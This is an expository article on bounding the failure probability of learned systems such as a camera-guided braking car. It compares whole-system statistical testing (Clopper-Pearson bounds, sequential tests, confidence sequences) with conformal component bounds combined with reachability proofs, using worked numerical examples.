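# Component bounds with formal verification versus whole-system sampling for learned systems

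## Two ways to bound the failure probability of a learned system

A learned system is a machine with at least one part whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules written by an engineer. That part is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A car that uses a neural network to judge distance from camera images is a learned system even if its brakes and the software that controls them are conventional. Before such a car is used on public roads, somebody has to argue that it is safe, and the argument usually ends with an upper bound on the probability that the car fails.

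Engineers bound the failure probability in two ways. In the *whole-system approach*, they run the complete car many times, on a track or in a simulator, and infer the failure probability from how often it fails. In the *component approach*, they measure the learned part's errors, set a statistical limit on them, and prove that the rest of the car stays safe whenever the error is within that limit. Both give a weaker guarantee than a proof that the car never fails.

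### Why an outright proof is rare

Formal verification uses a computer to prove that a design meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists its three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the system's environment, and the property to prove. The output is yes or no, and a no typically comes with an example run that breaks the property. All three inputs are hard to specify for a car with a camera.

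An engineer would like to prove that the network finds the pedestrian in every image that shows one. But *CAMUS* (2019) points out that any grid of pixel values is technically an image, few such grids make sense, and nobody can write down which ones do. Worse, anyone who could extract the number and position of the pedestrians from any image without mistakes would already have solved the problem that the network exists to solve. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduces a toolkit for analysing such systems, reaches a similar conclusion about formal specifications for perception. Seshia and his co-authors propose leaving the network unspecified and placing a requirement on the whole vehicle instead, for instance that it keep a minimum distance from every object. That requirement is easy to state and mentions no learned component.

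It does not change the other two inputs. The same three authors argue that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables an environment model should contain, and that a model that allows every conceivable behaviour produces so many spurious failures that verification is useless.

For the network itself, an annual competition in which research groups run their provers on shared problems gives a fair picture of what the tools can handle. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem. One of the standard tasks uses a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each. The vision transformers (a common design for image recognition) have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because the people who proposed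 them removed layers to make the proofs easier, and they classify about three in five small test pictures correctly. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but its task, like those for most of the image networks, concerns small changes to the pixels of particular pictures. Provers can fail to settle even questions of that kind. On six classifiers produced by certified training, a method meant to make such proofs succeed, the prover that won the 2026 competition left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unsettled after 1,000 seconds on each.

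One task in the competition resembles the camera car. A generator network draws a road image with a vehicle at a distance set by its input, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the prover must show that the two distances agree to within a margin. The combined network has only five inputs, which makes the proof tractable. Such a proof covers the images the generator can draw, and according to Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, it is still in question whether such generators are valid stand-ins for the real world. Some provers have begun to offer weaker guarantees. One entrant, NNV from Vanderbilt University, includes a statistical method for larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

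### What a probabilistic claim contains

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhaustive verification, which checks every possible behaviour of a system, from statistical verification, which covers only a chosen fraction. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical wording of a statistical requirement in an example about automatic emergency braking, where a regulator requires that the car stay at least x metres from the vehicle ahead in at least y% of cases, with confidence z.

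A "case" here is an *episode*, one complete run of the system from a randomly drawn start to a fixed end, such as a standstill. The *failure probability* is the chance that a new episode, drawn the same way as the tested ones, violates the safety requirement. Under the regulator's wording, this probability may be at most 100 − y percent.

*Confidence* is a property of the testing procedure. Testers see a finite number of episodes, and a lucky batch can make an unsafe car look safe. Confidence of 99% means that if many teams each collected a fresh batch and computed a bound in the same way, at least 99% of them would get a true bound. It does not mean that this particular car is safe with probability 99%.

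The distribution from which the testers drew the episodes is the easiest part of the claim to overlook. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, ran one driving policy in a simulator and checked one rule, that the car must not stay below a slow-speed threshold for more than three consecutive time steps. The policy kept the rule in 67.5% of 1,000 runs on a straight road followed by an intersection, but in only 43.1% on a straight road followed by a roundabout and a curve. Both figures are sound, but each describes the policy's reliability only for its own distribution of episodes. A failure probability is therefore not very informative unless its distribution is also given.

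### The two approaches

The whole-system approach treats the system as a black box. It is usually called statistical model checking, which Pomalapally and colleagues define as deciding from a finite set of runs, by a hypothesis test or a confidence interval, whether a system with random behaviour has a given property in a given scenario. The tester needs no model of the network, but does need a way to draw episodes, a rule that tells failure from success, and a large budget for runs. The standard calculation, the Clopper-Pearson bound, turns the number of failures in a fixed number of episodes into an exact limit on the failure probability. It holds for any number of episodes, provided they are independent and come from one distribution. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the bound to control policies and meets this condition by sampling the starting state and all sensing and action noise afresh for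 every episode.

The component approach analyzes the learned part separately from the rest of the system. Geng and colleagues write the network's output as the true quantity plus an error. The camera image is too hard to model, but the error is a number that can be measured with a better instrument. They use data to bound the error, then use that bound in a proof about the parts with known equations: the car's motion, the brakes, and the control program. The learned part can also be a model that predicts how the system will move. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) bounds such a model's prediction error over whole trajectories and uses a neural network prover for the remaining check.

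### A braking car

For example, a car drives at 10 m/s toward a stopped obstacle and must stop before touching it. A camera and a neural network produce a distance reading every 0.1 s, so the car moves 1 m between readings. The first time a reading is 13 m or less, the control program applies full braking and never releases it. Full braking stops the car in 10 m, which leaves a buffer of 13 − 10 = 3 m. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) analyses a car that also has regular distance estimates, a braking threshold, a braking distance, and a buffer between the threshold and the braking distance.

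How wrong may the camera be? The car has to begin braking while the true distance is still more than 10 m. Because it moves 1 m between readings, exactly one reading falls where the true distance is above 10 m and no more than 11 m, and that reading is the last chance. If it is at most 2 m too high, it shows at most 11 + 2 = 13 m, the brakes come on, and the car stops short. In one line:

13 m (threshold) − 10 m (braking distance) − 1 m (travel between readings) = 2 m (tolerable overestimate)

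An overestimate of 3 m is too much. At a true distance of 10.9 m the camera would show 13.9 m and the car would roll on; at the next reading, 9.9 m out, it would brake and come to rest 10 cm too late. Readings that are too low do no harm to this requirement, since they only make the car stop early. (A car that stops 25 m short for no reason is a nuisance, and in traffic a danger of another kind, which the example leaves aside.)

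The 3 m buffer always contains three readings, and the car hits the obstacle only if all three come out above 13 m. If each reading has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, the chance that all three do is 1 in a million, provided the errors are independent. But a low sun that fools the camera at 13 m will probably fool it at 12 m and 11 m as well. In the worst case, the three readings always fail together, and the chance of a collision is 1 in 100. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) includes such dependence in its model of emergency braking, where the chance of detecting the obstacle varies with the distance and with recent detections. For both approaches, it is therefore safer to treat each whole episode, rather than each reading, as one data point.

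### Certifying the car

A whole-system tester first specifies the ranges from which each episode's starting distance, obstacle type, weather and light are drawn at random. The car then drives at a foam or simulated obstacle until it either stops or collides, and the tester records which. After a fixed number of independent episodes, the Clopper-Pearson bound gives a claim such as "the failure probability is below 1%, with 95% confidence". The binomial distribution determines how many episodes such a claim requires.

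Testing a component takes more work on each drive but involves fewer crashes. An engineer mounts a precise laser beside the camera to measure the true distance. For each approach, the engineer records the largest amount by which any camera reading exceeded the true distance on the way down to the 10 m mark. Suppose the engineer does this for 99 approaches.

Conformal prediction uses the 99 old errors to set a limit on the next one. It requires the 100 errors to be *exchangeable*, which means that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors. It exceeds the 95th smallest old error only if it lands in one of the top five places, which has a probability of at most 5%. In general, with N past errors and a tolerated miss probability α, the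 limit is the error at rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Lindemann and colleagues give the short proof, which assumes nothing about how the network works or the shape of the errors' distribution. With only ten past errors and α = 5%, the rank is 11, which exceeds the number of errors, so the limit is infinite. Unlike the tester's figures, the 5% is an average over the random draw of both the 99 past approaches and the new one, with no separate confidence level.

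Readings within one approach are not exchangeable, as the low-sun example shows. Geng and colleagues describe two ways around this. An engineer can set a separate limit for each time step and divide α among the steps, but this makes the limits very wide over a long run. The engineer can instead treat each trajectory as one item, most simply by taking the worst overestimate from each approach.

Suppose the 95th smallest error is 1.6 m, which is within the 2 m tolerance. The proof must still show that this tolerance suffices from every starting point. *Reachability analysis* does this by moving a whole set of states forward in time at once. The result at each moment is a *reachable set*, a region that contains every state the system can be in at that moment under the stated limits on disturbance. Suppose the first reading comes between 41 and 40 m from the obstacle. Cars that have not yet braked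 are between 40 and 39 m away at the second reading, between 39 and 38 m at the third, and so on. If no reading is more than 2 m too high, every car at 11 m or less must brake, so every car has started braking by the reading it takes between 11 and 10 m. A car that first brakes there stops just short of the obstacle. A car that brakes at the first reading, because that reading was too low, stops up to 31 m away. The final reachable set therefore runs from just above 0 to 31 m and does not touch the obstacle, which completes the proof.

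Real dynamics are more complicated, so the tools enclose the true set in a simpler shape, such as an ellipsoid or a polynomial with an error margin. The shape is deliberately a little larger than the true set, so if it overlaps the obstacle, the car may still be safe, but the engineer has not proved it.

Contracts connect the pieces of the argument. A *contract* is a statement that a component guarantees one property whenever its inputs satisfy another. For example, the control program commands full braking and holds it whenever the reading is 13 m or less. Vin and colleagues split their emergency-braking system into perception, control and actuation, give each a contract, and allow a different kind of evidence for each. In our car example, the 99 approaches support the camera's contract (no reading more than 2 m too high), a proof from the code supports the program's, and a workshop test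 supports the brakes' (a stop within 10 m).

The component method shows that a new episode ends in a collision with probability at most 5%, but the true probability may be far lower. A reading that is 4 m too high at a distance of 35 m breaks the camera's contract but endangers nobody, because dozens of readings are still to come. It still counts in full toward the conformal limit, whereas only collisions count in whole-system testing.

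### Data, assumptions and updates

To support the same claim, the tester needs only one bit per episode, whether the car failed, but has to run the complete car and needs more runs to bound rarer failures. The engineer never has to let the car hit anything, but needs the true distance at every reading, and a loose error limit may make the proof fail.

The two methods also differ in how explicit their assumptions are. Both assume that new episodes resemble the old ones, but the component argument also includes a written assumption that the car can stop within 10 m. On a wet road where the car needs 12.5 m, that assumption is false, and the car can hit the obstacle even with a perfect camera. A failure count from a dry track would be just as misleading on the wet road, but readers could not tell this from the count unless the testers had recorded the state of the road.

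Manufacturers retrain networks after certifying a system. Vin and colleagues argue that any change to a system invalidates every earlier whole-system test, whereas a component-based argument needs new evidence only for the component that changed. For the braking car, retraining the camera's network would require new camera data but leave the braking proof unchanged. But a new version of the control program can also change the camera's viewpoints, and therefore its errors. It is unclear how much of either certificate remains valid after an update.

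## What counting whole-system failures proves

Suppose the braking car is tested for N episodes and collides in k of them. The ratio k/N estimates the failure probability, but it is a poor safety claim because it is zero for a car with no collisions in ten episodes and also for a car with none in ten thousand. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure probability accounts for the number of episodes, so at the same confidence level it is much lower for the second car.

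### From a count to a bound

Suppose the car's true failure probability is p, which nobody knows. If the episodes are independent, the number of collisions in N episodes follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing k collisions or fewer falls steadily as p rises. When p is small, a low count is what anyone would expect. When p is large, a low count takes luck. The tester picks δ, the tolerated chance of ending up with a wrong bound (5% for 95% confidence), and raises the candidate value of p until the chance of k or fewer collisions has dropped to δ. That value is the upper bound U:

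P(k or fewer failures in N episodes, if the failure probability is U) = δ

The bound is wrong when U is below the true p. This happens only if the tester sees a failure count so low that, at the true p, the chance of a count that low or lower is under δ. All such counts together have a probability under δ, whatever p is. With δ = 0.05, a campaign therefore has at most a 5% chance of producing a wrong bound.

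With no collisions, the left side is just the chance of N clean episodes in a row, and the condition for claiming a failure probability of at most p becomes:

(1 − p)^N ≤ δ

For p = 1% and δ = 5%, 299 episodes without a failure are enough, while 298 fall just short because 0.99^298 is 0.05004. For p = 0.1%, the number is 2,995. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/p failure-free episodes. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% only increases the 299 to 459, but lowering p by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many episodes.

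Collisions do not rule out a claim, but they make it more expensive. At 95% confidence, the tester needs this many episodes:

| Collisions seen | To claim at most 1% | To claim at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The tester has to choose N before the first episode. Someone who planned 299 episodes and saw one collision can claim only that the failure probability is at most 1.58%; with two collisions, the bound is 2.09%. Running another 174 episodes to reach the second row of the table breaks the guarantee, as explained below.

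The main attraction of the whole-system approach is that the number of test episodes required does not depend on the car. The tester needs 299 clean episodes whether the network has 13,000 parameters or 138 million, and whether the requirement concerns one braking manoeuvre or an hour of city traffic.

Many tools use an older and simpler formula, which goes by the name of Okamoto or Hoeffding. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, compare the two. To estimate a probability to within ±ε, the Okamoto formula requires

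N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

which comes to 18,445 episodes for ±1% at 95% confidence. The Clopper-Pearson interval needs at most 9,701, and that worst case arises when the probability is near one half. Neither figure is directly comparable with 299, because estimating an unknown probability to within a point on either side is harder than showing that a rare event is rare. But the Okamoto formula does badly on the easier question too. Its one-sided version needs 14,979 clean episodes to support the claim that 299 support under Clopper-Pearson, and about 1.5 million for the 0.1% claim. The formula takes no account of the fact that counts of rare events vary much less than counts of coin flips, so its cost grows with the square of 1/ε.

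### Deciding while the episodes come in

Fixing the number of episodes in advance is wasteful. If the first five episodes all end in collisions, the other 294 are unnecessary. A plan that allows no collisions also rejects some good cars. A car with a failure probability of only 0.1% has about a 26% chance of at least one collision in 299 episodes.

During the Second World War, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, encountered a decision problem. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how it led the statistician Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis. A sequential test checks the evidence after each trial and may stop early without losing its error guarantee. Wald's version is the *sequential probability ratio test*.

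The tester first chooses an acceptable failure probability (here 0.1%) and an unacceptable one (1%). The tester also chooses the error rates for rejecting an acceptable car and for accepting an unacceptable one, here 5% each. The tester then tracks only the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the car fails in 1% of episodes, divided by their probability if it fails in 0.1% of episodes. The ratio starts at 1 and changes after every episode.

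- A clean episode multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.
- A collision multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, which is 10.
- If the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, the tester stops and rejects the car.
- If it falls to 1/19, the tester stops and accepts the car.
- Otherwise the tester runs another episode.

A run with no collisions brings the ratio down to 1/19 after 326 episodes. Each collision multiplies the ratio by ten, and it takes about 254 more clean episodes to bring it back down. The tester rejects the car if a second collision comes by episode 185 or a third by episode 440. If the car hits the obstacle only once, after 200 clean episodes, the ratio jumps from 0.16 to 1.6, and the tester accepts the car after 581 episodes.

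The sequential test needs 27 more episodes than the plain count when there are no collisions, but it lets the tester continue after a collision. A fixed plan that met both error limits would take 628 episodes and allow two collisions. For a car that fails 0.1% of the time, the sequential test ends after roughly 400 episodes on average, though there is no limit on how long a single campaign can run.

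The sequential test's guarantee rests on a theorem that Wald proved in 1945, which *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* states as follows: if a hypothesis is true, the chance that the likelihood ratio against it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α, however many observations the tester makes. The thresholds of 19 and 1/19 are Wald's approximation, and they can let through up to 5.3% of unacceptable cars. A strict 5% limit requires thresholds of 20 and 1/20, which raise the number of clean episodes needed from 326 to 332.

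An accepted car may fail more than 0.1% of the time. If its true failure probability is 0.5%, between the test's two values of 0.1% and 1%, the test may accept or reject it, and neither verdict counts as an error. Budde and colleagues call this range the indifference region and treat the test as sound only if users read the region's width as part of the stated error. Acceptance therefore supports the same kind of claim as before, that cars that fail 1% of the time or more are accepted no more than about one time in twenty.

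### Why nobody may keep recomputing the fixed bound

Wald's test allows the tester to check the result after every episode, but the Clopper-Pearson bound does not. Suppose the tester recomputes the bound after each episode and stops as soon as it drops below 1%. If a car fails exactly 1% of the time, any claim of "below 1%" is wrong. This car has a 5.0% chance of completing 299 episodes without a collision, which is enough to certify it. If it has one collision in those episodes, the tester continues to 473, where the bound drops below 1% unless there has been a second collision. This adds 2.6 percentage points to the chance of a false certificate. Continuing to 628 episodes with two collisions adds another 1.8. The chance is then 9.3%, almost twice the stated 5%, and it keeps growing for as long as the tester continues.

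If a tester keeps checking a standard confidence interval as episodes accumulate, the probability that it will exclude the true failure rate at some point grows to certainty. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the law of the iterated logarithm. After N episodes, the interval has a width proportional to 1/√N, but the law shows that the gap between the observed and true failure rates exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√N infinitely often. A tester who can sample indefinitely and choose when to stop will therefore eventually find an interval that excludes the true rate. This may take extremely long, because the largest gaps shrink only slightly more slowly than the interval. In practice, the harm comes from the first thousand episodes, when the probability of a wrong interval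 roughly doubles.

This mistake is common. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes peeking at the data to choose the sample size as a well-known form of p-hacking. Kueffner and colleagues list six earlier works on model checking whose correctness proofs fail because the procedure uses its full error allowance for every interval it computes. They study models with unknown transition probabilities, where a program alternates between sampling and computing until the answer is precise enough, but the same statistics apply to the car.

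The remedy is a *confidence sequence*, which Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define as a sequence of confidence intervals that is valid uniformly over an unbounded time horizon. The difference from an ordinary bound lies in where the word "every" stands:

- Ordinary bound: for every N, the bound at N is right with probability at least 95%.
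- Confidence sequence: with probability at least 95%, the bounds are right at every N.

The tester can then stop whenever they like, for any reason, and the latest bound holds.

One way to build such a sequence is to divide the 5% among the planned looks, with half going to the first look, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. The shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance that any of the bounds is wrong is at most 5%. The tester needs more episodes for the same bound, 368 clean ones at the first look instead of 299, or 636 with one collision at the second look instead of 473. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if the shares halve each time and the looks are evenly spaced, the interval never closes in on the true value, however much data arrives. Shares that shrink like 1/i², where i is the number of the look, avoid this.

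A more efficient construction extends Wald's idea. For each candidate failure probability q, the tester compares two forecasts of a collision. One is always q, and the other is updated before each episode using the results so far. After each episode, the tester divides the probability that the updated forecast gave to the outcome by the probability that the constant forecast gave, and multiplies these ratios together across episodes. If q is the true value, the product ever reaches 20 in at most 5% of campaigns. The tester can therefore rule out every q whose product reaches 20, and the largest remaining q is the upper bound. Wald's own test uses a constant for the second forecast (0.1% in the example), and Kueffner and colleagues identify replacing it with an updated forecast as the crucial change.

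The number of episodes this takes depends on how the second forecaster begins. If it starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely, the tester needs 984 episodes without a failure to rule out a failure probability of 1%. If it forecasts 0.1% throughout, 332 are enough, and the procedure is again Wald's strict test. Kueffner and colleagues found that their best sequences lost surprisingly little precision compared with a Clopper-Pearson interval computed only once, but they tested this on distributions with 2 or 50 roughly equally likely outcomes, at 90% confidence. The loss can be larger for rare failures, as in the 984-episode case, and a tester who knows in advance that the car is probably good should build that into the forecast.

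### Intervals that are too narrow

Software can give a wrong bound even to a tester who checks the results only once. Budde and colleagues reviewed the default methods in eleven statistical model checkers, which simulate a probabilistic model and report an interval for a requested probability. They call a method sound if, whatever the true probability is, the interval contains it at least as often as the stated confidence requires. Of the eight tools that accept a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method by default, and three of those five used the Okamoto formula, which gives wider intervals than necessary. Of the ten tools that accept a target precision and choose the number of runs themselves, only two used a sound method by default.

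Many of the unsound intervals come from the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many observations roughly follow a bell curve. The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus a margin proportional to the observed spread. If every run is clean, the observed rate and spread are both zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point zero. For example, if a car fails on 1% of runs, a test of 50 runs has about a 60% chance of being all clean, and the estimated failure probability is then exactly zero at any confidence level.

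More refined formulas fix the worst of this, but most of them meet the stated confidence only on average over all probabilities from 0 to 1. Budde and colleagues argue that this is not enough, since a user has one system with one true probability. The Wilson interval with continuity correction, one of the better approximations, still falls short of the stated confidence when that confidence is high and the probability is close to 0 or 1, the range that matters for a safety claim.

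The most common fault in tools that choose their own number of runs is stopping as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough. One tool did this with Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are sound when computed once. But their width depends on the observed failure rate. A lucky streak of episodes without failures narrows the interval, so the procedure tends to stop when the estimated failure rate is too low.

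Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval for a fixed number of runs and advise against ever using the Okamoto formula for probabilities. For a target precision, they would compute the number of runs in advance from the worst case (the 9,701 above). A user could also set aside part of the error allowance for a rough first estimate, then use the rest to calculate how many more runs are needed, given that estimate. Budde and colleagues built these recommendations into their simulator, MODES, which had used an unsound default for choosing the number of runs. They note that the advice does not depend on the system under study, so it also applies to a driving simulator. They treat sequential intervals mostly as a source of errors, but the confidence sequences of Kueffner and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Budde paper, are sound and allow early stopping.

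### Very small probabilities

The 3/p rule requires an impractical amount of testing when p has to be tiny. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, is the best-known early statement of this problem. It starts from a traditional requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours between failures, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies under test at once. One failure is also too few to estimate the failure rate well, so the test would have to run even longer.

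They then consider ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one program with published data, the trend reaches the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Running tests faster than real time helps only when the system receives inputs rarely. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a month, all the testing takes 16 days. But a flight control computer handles ten inputs a second, so the same tests would run no faster than real time.

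Multiplying the failure probabilities of a system's parts is valid only if the parts fail independently, and testing cannot settle whether they do. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, which vote on every output. If each version fails independently once in a million executions, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion. Running once a second, the system then fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Without independence, the figure could be anything from zero to about 1%. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century of tests will most likely show no joint failure, even though the system is hundreds of times less reliable than independence would imply. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a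 million inputs, and failures coincided far more often than independence predicts. The same difficulty arises in multiplying the failure probabilities of the three camera readings that the braking car takes in the last 3 m before the obstacle.

Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

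Simulation makes a test of this size somewhat more practical. A braking episode lasts perhaps ten seconds, so 3 billion failure-free episodes amount to about 950 years of driving, which a thousand computers running in real time could simulate in a year. The bound would then hold for the simulated car, so someone would still have to argue that the simulated camera images mislead the network as often as real ones do.

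Pass-or-fail counting also discards information that might help. It counts a car that stops 1 cm short of the obstacle as a success, just like one that stops 3 m short. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) instead record a robustness value for each run, which measures how far the run was from breaking the requirement. A small model racing car that comes within 1 m of a wall has a robustness of 1. From these values they compute an upper bound on a risk measure, which can describe the bad tail of the distribution as well as its average. They worry that testers who use statistical model checking may look only at average performance. Robustness values show whether a car with no failures was comfortably or barely safe, but they do not by themselves support a one-in-a-billion claim.

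### Choices that have no probabilities

Every bound so far assumes that the tester can draw episodes at random. For light and weather there may be records to draw from, but there may be no defensible probability that the driver in the next lane will cut in or hold back. Computer scientists call such choices nondeterministic, and a model that contains both random events and free choices is a *Markov decision process*. A *strategy* is a rule that fixes every free choice. The model has a single failure probability to estimate only after someone has picked a strategy.

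D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that many tools make every free choice uniformly at random without telling the user. For the car, this would mean a neighbouring driver who tosses a coin at each moment to decide whether to cut in. The resulting failure probability is correct for that driver but may be far too low for an aggressive one.

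Strategy sampling tries many strategies instead. Storing a full strategy takes an entry for every state of the model, which requires too much memory for a large model, so D'Argenio and colleagues represent each strategy by a single 32-bit number. When the simulation reaches a state with three options, for example, the program combines the strategy's number with a description of the state and passes the result to a hash function, which always returns the same output for the same input. It then divides the output by three and uses the remainder to choose an option. A given number always leads to the same choice in a given state, so it defines a complete strategy. The tester draws many numbers at random, runs a batch of episodes for each, and looks for the strategy under which the car fails most often.

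If a tester computes a separate 95% bound for each of 100 strategies, the probability that at least one bound is wrong can be close to 100%. The usual correction divides the 5% error allowance by 100. Each strategy then needs 757 clean episodes instead of 299 to support a claim that its failure rate is below 1%, or 75,700 episodes in all.

The more serious limitation is that the search can miss the worst strategy. If the neighbour has two options in each of 40 states, there are about 1.1 trillion strategies, 256 times as many as 32-bit numbers can represent. Finding a bad strategy proves that the car can fail at least as often as it does under that strategy, but the search proves nothing about the strategies it didn't try. D'Argenio and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of sampling in constant memory, because ruling out a worse strategy requires knowing how likely the sampling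 was to hit the worst one, and working that out would essentially mean solving the original problem.

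## What a component bound plus a proof establishes, and how much data it needs

Sampling cannot account for a worst case that never appears in the sample. The component approach partly solves this problem because its proof covers every pattern of errors within the limit, including patterns that never occurred in a test drive. A short theorem combines the statistical bound on the component with the proof.

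### The joining theorem

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, gave an early form of the theorem, and Geng and colleagues later restated it with a short proof. Both describe the system in three lines:

next state = f(state, control)
reading = g(state) + error
control = h(reading)

For the braking car, the state is the distance to the obstacle, the speed, and whether the brakes are on. The function f is the car's physics, g returns the true distance, and h is the program that brakes at 13 m.

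The theorem needs three things:

- Every episode starts somewhere in a known set X₀.
- In a new episode, the error stays within a limit b at every step, with probability at least 1 − α.
- The sets X₁ to X_T are reachable sets for the limit b. Each X_k contains every state the car could be in at step k if it started in X₀ and no error exceeded b.

So with probability at least 1 − α, the car is inside X_k at every step k. If none of these sets touches the obstacle, the car collides with probability at most α.

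This holds because the reachable sets cover every episode in which no error exceeds b, so the car can leave them only if at least one error exceeds b. The probability of such an error in an episode is at most α, so the probability that the car leaves the sets is also at most α.

The proof does not assume that the readings within an episode are independent. The reachable sets allow for any sequence of errors up to b, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the car's position, so the theorem still holds if a low sun causes errors of up to b in three readings in a row. The result is conservative because the sets also include sequences that would almost never occur.

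The second requirement is the only statistical one, and conformal prediction meets it if the engineer scores each calibration episode (an episode used to set the limit) by its largest error. The new episode must come from the same source as the calibration episodes. Geng and colleagues therefore collect on-policy data, meaning data gathered while the controller to be deployed is driving the system. Lindemann and colleagues explain that changing the controller would shift the distribution of the errors. Suppose a car slows down gradually as its distance reading falls. An overestimate keeps its speed up, the higher speed blurs the image, and the blur may cause another overestimate. Errors recorded while a cautious human drove would not include this loop. Waite and colleagues leave the use of data from a different controller to future work.

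The equations for f must also be right. Waite and colleagues leave random disturbances out of the car's motion for simplicity, though they note that the method can handle them.

A single limit b counts overestimates far from the obstacle, which are harmless, as much as those close to it. Geng and colleagues split the states into regions and give each region its own limit and its own share of α. If the limit in region i fails in at most a fraction α_i of episodes, the chance that any limit fails is at most the sum of the α_i, however the regions' errors are related. For the braking car, the engineer can split the road 13 m from the obstacle, put no limit on errors farther away, and assign the whole 5% to the last stretch. In most systems the harmless region is harder to identify, and Geng and colleagues search for good boundaries with a program that favours tight limits in the states the system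 visits early and often.

Setting a finite limit that at most 5% of new episodes exceed takes at least 19 calibration episodes. Splitting that 5% equally among seven regions raises the minimum to 139 calibration episodes for each region.

### What "99.9%" means after calibration

If an engineer records 999 approaches, the conformal rule for α = 0.1% sets the limit at the largest overestimate among them, because the required rank is 1,000 × 0.999 = 999. With fewer than 999 approaches, the limit would be infinite.

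The 99.9% is an average over all the batches of 999 approaches that the engineer might have recorded. A limit's *coverage* is the share of all new approaches that stay within it, and the coverage of the limit from the engineer's one batch may be above or below 99.9%.

The chance that it is high enough is easy to calculate. Let q be the overestimate that exactly 99.9% of new approaches stay within. The engineer's limit has a coverage of at least 99.9% if at least one of the recorded approaches reached q. Each approach falls short of q with probability 0.999, so all 999 fall short with probability

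0.999^999 ≈ 36.8%

The engineer can therefore be only about 63% confident that the limit covers 99.9% of new approaches. For about one batch in twenty, the limit leaves out more than 0.3% of them, three times the intended share. For other batches it leaves out far less than 0.1%, so the average across batches is still 0.1%.

To be 95% confident, the engineer needs n approaches with 0.999^n ≤ 0.05, which means at least 2,995. The whole-system tester solved the same inequality for a car with no collisions. This kind of guarantee is called *calibration-conditional* because it concerns the calibration data the engineer actually has.

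With the 99 approaches of the original example, the engineer took the 95th smallest error as the limit, which gives 95% coverage on average. The confidence that this limit covers at least 95% of approaches is about 56%. For 95% confidence, the engineer would have to use the 98th smallest error, which is more likely to exceed the 2 m tolerance and make the proof fail.

The difference matters most for a camera that is slightly too poor. Suppose a camera's error exceeds 2 m on 6% of approaches, so a claim of 5% would be false. The 95th smallest of 99 errors will still be within 2 m about 28% of the time, and the engineer will then issue the false claim. With the 98th smallest, this happens 1.6% of the time. The average guarantee permits the 28% because it covers only the chance that the next approach exceeds the limit, not how often a poor camera passes.

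Lindemann and colleagues give corrections that turn the average guarantee into a calibration-conditional one by using a higher rank. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which also underlies the Okamoto formula, and both require more data than necessary. For 99.9% coverage at 95% confidence, this correction gives a finite limit only after about 1.5 million episodes. A second formula, designed for small α, needs about 17,000. They also mention an exact version, which has no simple closed formula but needs only 2,995. A software package that uses one of the simpler formulas can therefore make the component approach appear to need hundreds of times more data than it does.

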